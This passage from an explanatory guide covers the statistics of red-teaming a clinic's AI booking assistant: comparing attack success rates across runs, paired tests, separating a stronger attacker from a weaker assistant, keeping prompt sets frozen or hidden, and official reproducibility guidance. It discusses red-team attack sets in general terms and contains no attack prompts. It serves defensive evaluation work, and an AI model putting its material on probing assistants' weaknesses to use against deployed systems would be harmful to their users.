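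z = (0.36 − 0.24) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.12 / 0.092 ≈ 1.31

A z of 1.31 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.19. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear in about one pair of runs in five. The p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the clinic can't conclude that the true rate changed.

Now suppose that both runs used the frozen January set. The clinic can compare each goal's two results and ignore the goals whose result didn't change. If the 12 goals that succeeded in the first run succeeded again, and six others succeeded only in the second, then six goals changed, all for the worse. If the assistant hadn't changed, each of these six would have been equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of all six changing in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03, so the same 12 and 18 successes are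 now fairly good evidence that the assistant got worse. This is the exact version of McNemar's test.

To do this, the clinic needs the result for each goal, because the totals alone aren't enough. If nine goals newly succeeded and three stopped succeeding, the totals would still be 12 and 18, but the p-value would be about 0.15.

Some goals are much easier than others, and pairing removes that source of variation by comparing each goal with itself. But the result applies only to those 50 prompts. The coin-toss calculation also assumes that goals change independently, which is doubtful here. One careless edit to the assistant's privacy instructions could make all five prompts from a privacy plugin succeed, and those successes would be closer to one piece of evidence than five.

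Runs that use fresh prompts need much larger samples. If the true rates were 24 and 36 percent, the clinic would need roughly 230 goals in each run to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level. Erdem calculates that 100 runs estimate a success rate near 50 percent to within about 10 points either way, and the same method gives about 13 points for 50 runs.

Checking many categories separately also creates false alarms. If the clinic tests ten plugins at the 0.05 level and nothing has changed, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The clinic should choose its main comparison before seeing the results and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

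### Weaker assistant or stronger attacker

Even when a rise from 12 to 18 with fresh June prompts isn't due to chance, it may come from a weaker assistant or a stronger attacker model. The clinic can separate the two by running both sets of attacks against both versions of the assistant. The invented results below all start at 12 and end at 18, so a tester who ran only the first and last combinations couldn't tell them apart.

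| What really happened | January attacks, January assistant | January attacks, June assistant | June attacks, January assistant | June attacks, June assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker got stronger | 12 | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| The assistant got weaker | 12 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| The assistant gained a weakness that only the June attacks find | 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

In the first row, changing the assistant adds one success whichever attacks the clinic uses, and changing the attacks adds five. In the second row, changing the assistant adds five and changing the attacks adds one. In the third, neither change alone affects the number of successes. That could happen if the developers added a way to rebook by text message in April and the clinic mentioned it in June's purpose description. The January prompts would then never try to rebook by text, and the January assistant would have no such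 feature to attack.

The January assistant may no longer be available, especially if it ran on a hosted model that has since been shut down. The clinic can still run the January prompts against the June assistant. In the first row, the result would rise from 12 to 13 with the old prompts and to 18 with the new ones, which suggests that most of the increase came from the attacker. The clinic could not test only whether the June prompts would also have beaten the January assistant.

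One grader should score all four sets of replies, ideally in one session. The clinic shouldn't conclude much from small differences. Comparing 13 successes with 18, on separate sets of 50 prompts, gives a p-value of about 0.28, so a real clinic would need more goals to be confident about any of these rows.

For adaptive attacks, "January attacks" has to mean new conversations between the January attacker model and each assistant. A clinic that has lost access to its hosted attacker model can fill in the table only for its static prompts.

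### When a frozen set goes stale

The main objection to frozen sets is that they become less informative over time. The developers may fix the assistant only against the prompts they have seen, while attackers invent techniques that the January prompts don't contain. After a few rounds, the clinic could report an ASR of zero on an assistant that current attackers could still break.

Evaluators of model capabilities have the same problem with public benchmarks, so they hold back some of the questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to adjust a test on one set of items and report results on another they haven't seen. It suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for adjustment and the rest for the final result, but says the number of items in each set matters more than the percentages. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation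 Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a US government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen.

For the clinic, this would mean showing the developers about 38 of the 50 prompts and hiding the other 12. With only 12 hidden prompts, a success rate near 50 percent would be uncertain by about 25 points either way. The clinic would do better to generate several hundred prompts in January, which costs little, and hide most of them. Developers usually need a description of the weakness and a few examples, not every prompt that exploited it.

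Keeping the prompts secret slows the decline in their usefulness but doesn't stop it, because they still won't include next year's techniques. It is better to run a fixed set and a fresh set side by side. The fixed set shows whether the assistant has changed, and the fresh set shows how well it handles current attacks.

Suppose that by June the number of successful attacks from the fixed set has fallen from 12 to 2, while a fresh set produces 14. The assistant has improved on the old prompts, but the clinic can't tell whether the developers patched only those prompts or the new attacks are stronger. If the January assistant is still available, the clinic can run the fresh set against it. About 14 successes would suggest that the developers patched the old prompts without fixing the underlying weaknesses, while about 30 would suggest that both the assistant in general and the attacker have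 improved.

The clinic can also use each set twice and then retire it. It runs set A in January, sets A and B in June, and sets B and C the following January, so consecutive runs always share a set. This doubles the number of prompts sent, which is a small expense when testing a booking assistant but a larger one for a company that runs thousands of adaptive conversations.

Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy* describes a feature that adds a target's past failures to later scans as regression tests. This helps catch old weaknesses that return, but it distorts the ASR. If the feature adds January's 12 successful attacks to 50 new prompts, the June run has 62 tests. If the assistant has not changed, the result might be 24 successes out of 62, or 39 percent, instead of 24 percent. If the developers have blocked all 12 old attacks and nothing else, it would be 12 out of 62, or 19 percent. Neither figure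 is comparable with January's, so the clinic should report old failures separately. Renaming the assistant in the configuration would separate it from its history, because Promptfoo identifies the target by its label.

### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance on reproducibility is general, and the most detailed documents don't cover red-teaming. According to the international network's summary, the third appendix to the safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity roughly means that the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and external validity means that the result holds outside the test.

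The code is voluntary. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who led the drafting of that chapter describe it as a tool that providers of general-purpose models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may show compliance in other ways, the rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement was due to begin a year later. The clinic only uses a model, so the code doesn't apply to it, though the company that supplies the model may have to show that its own red-team results are reproducible. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) offers such companies practical suggestions, from test design to documentation.

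The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft describes its practices as voluntary and preliminary, and acknowledges that consistent methods for making AI evaluations reproducible "are only beginning to emerge". It covers automated benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of questions with automatic scoring. Unlike an adaptive attack that rewrites itself for each target, a frozen attack set with an automatic grader resembles such a benchmark, so the clinic could borrow much of the advice for it.

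For its companion report on uncertainty, AI 800-3, NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks and used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is and divides the variation in scores among its sources. In red-teaming, this method could separate the difficulty of the clinic's goals from the randomness of the assistant's replies, which the simple tests above can't do. It would require several attempts at each goal and someone who knows how to fit the statistical model.

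The international network builds on NIST's draft and is more specific about attempts and graders. It recommends running several trials per item, reporting uncertainty estimates with every result, and checking automated graders against human judgment on a representative sample. It says it is still an open question which of these practices an evaluator with little money should put first. A clinic with one IT person could reasonably start by saving the prompts and replies, because it can regrade or properly analyse them later but cannot recover replies that the tool has deleted.
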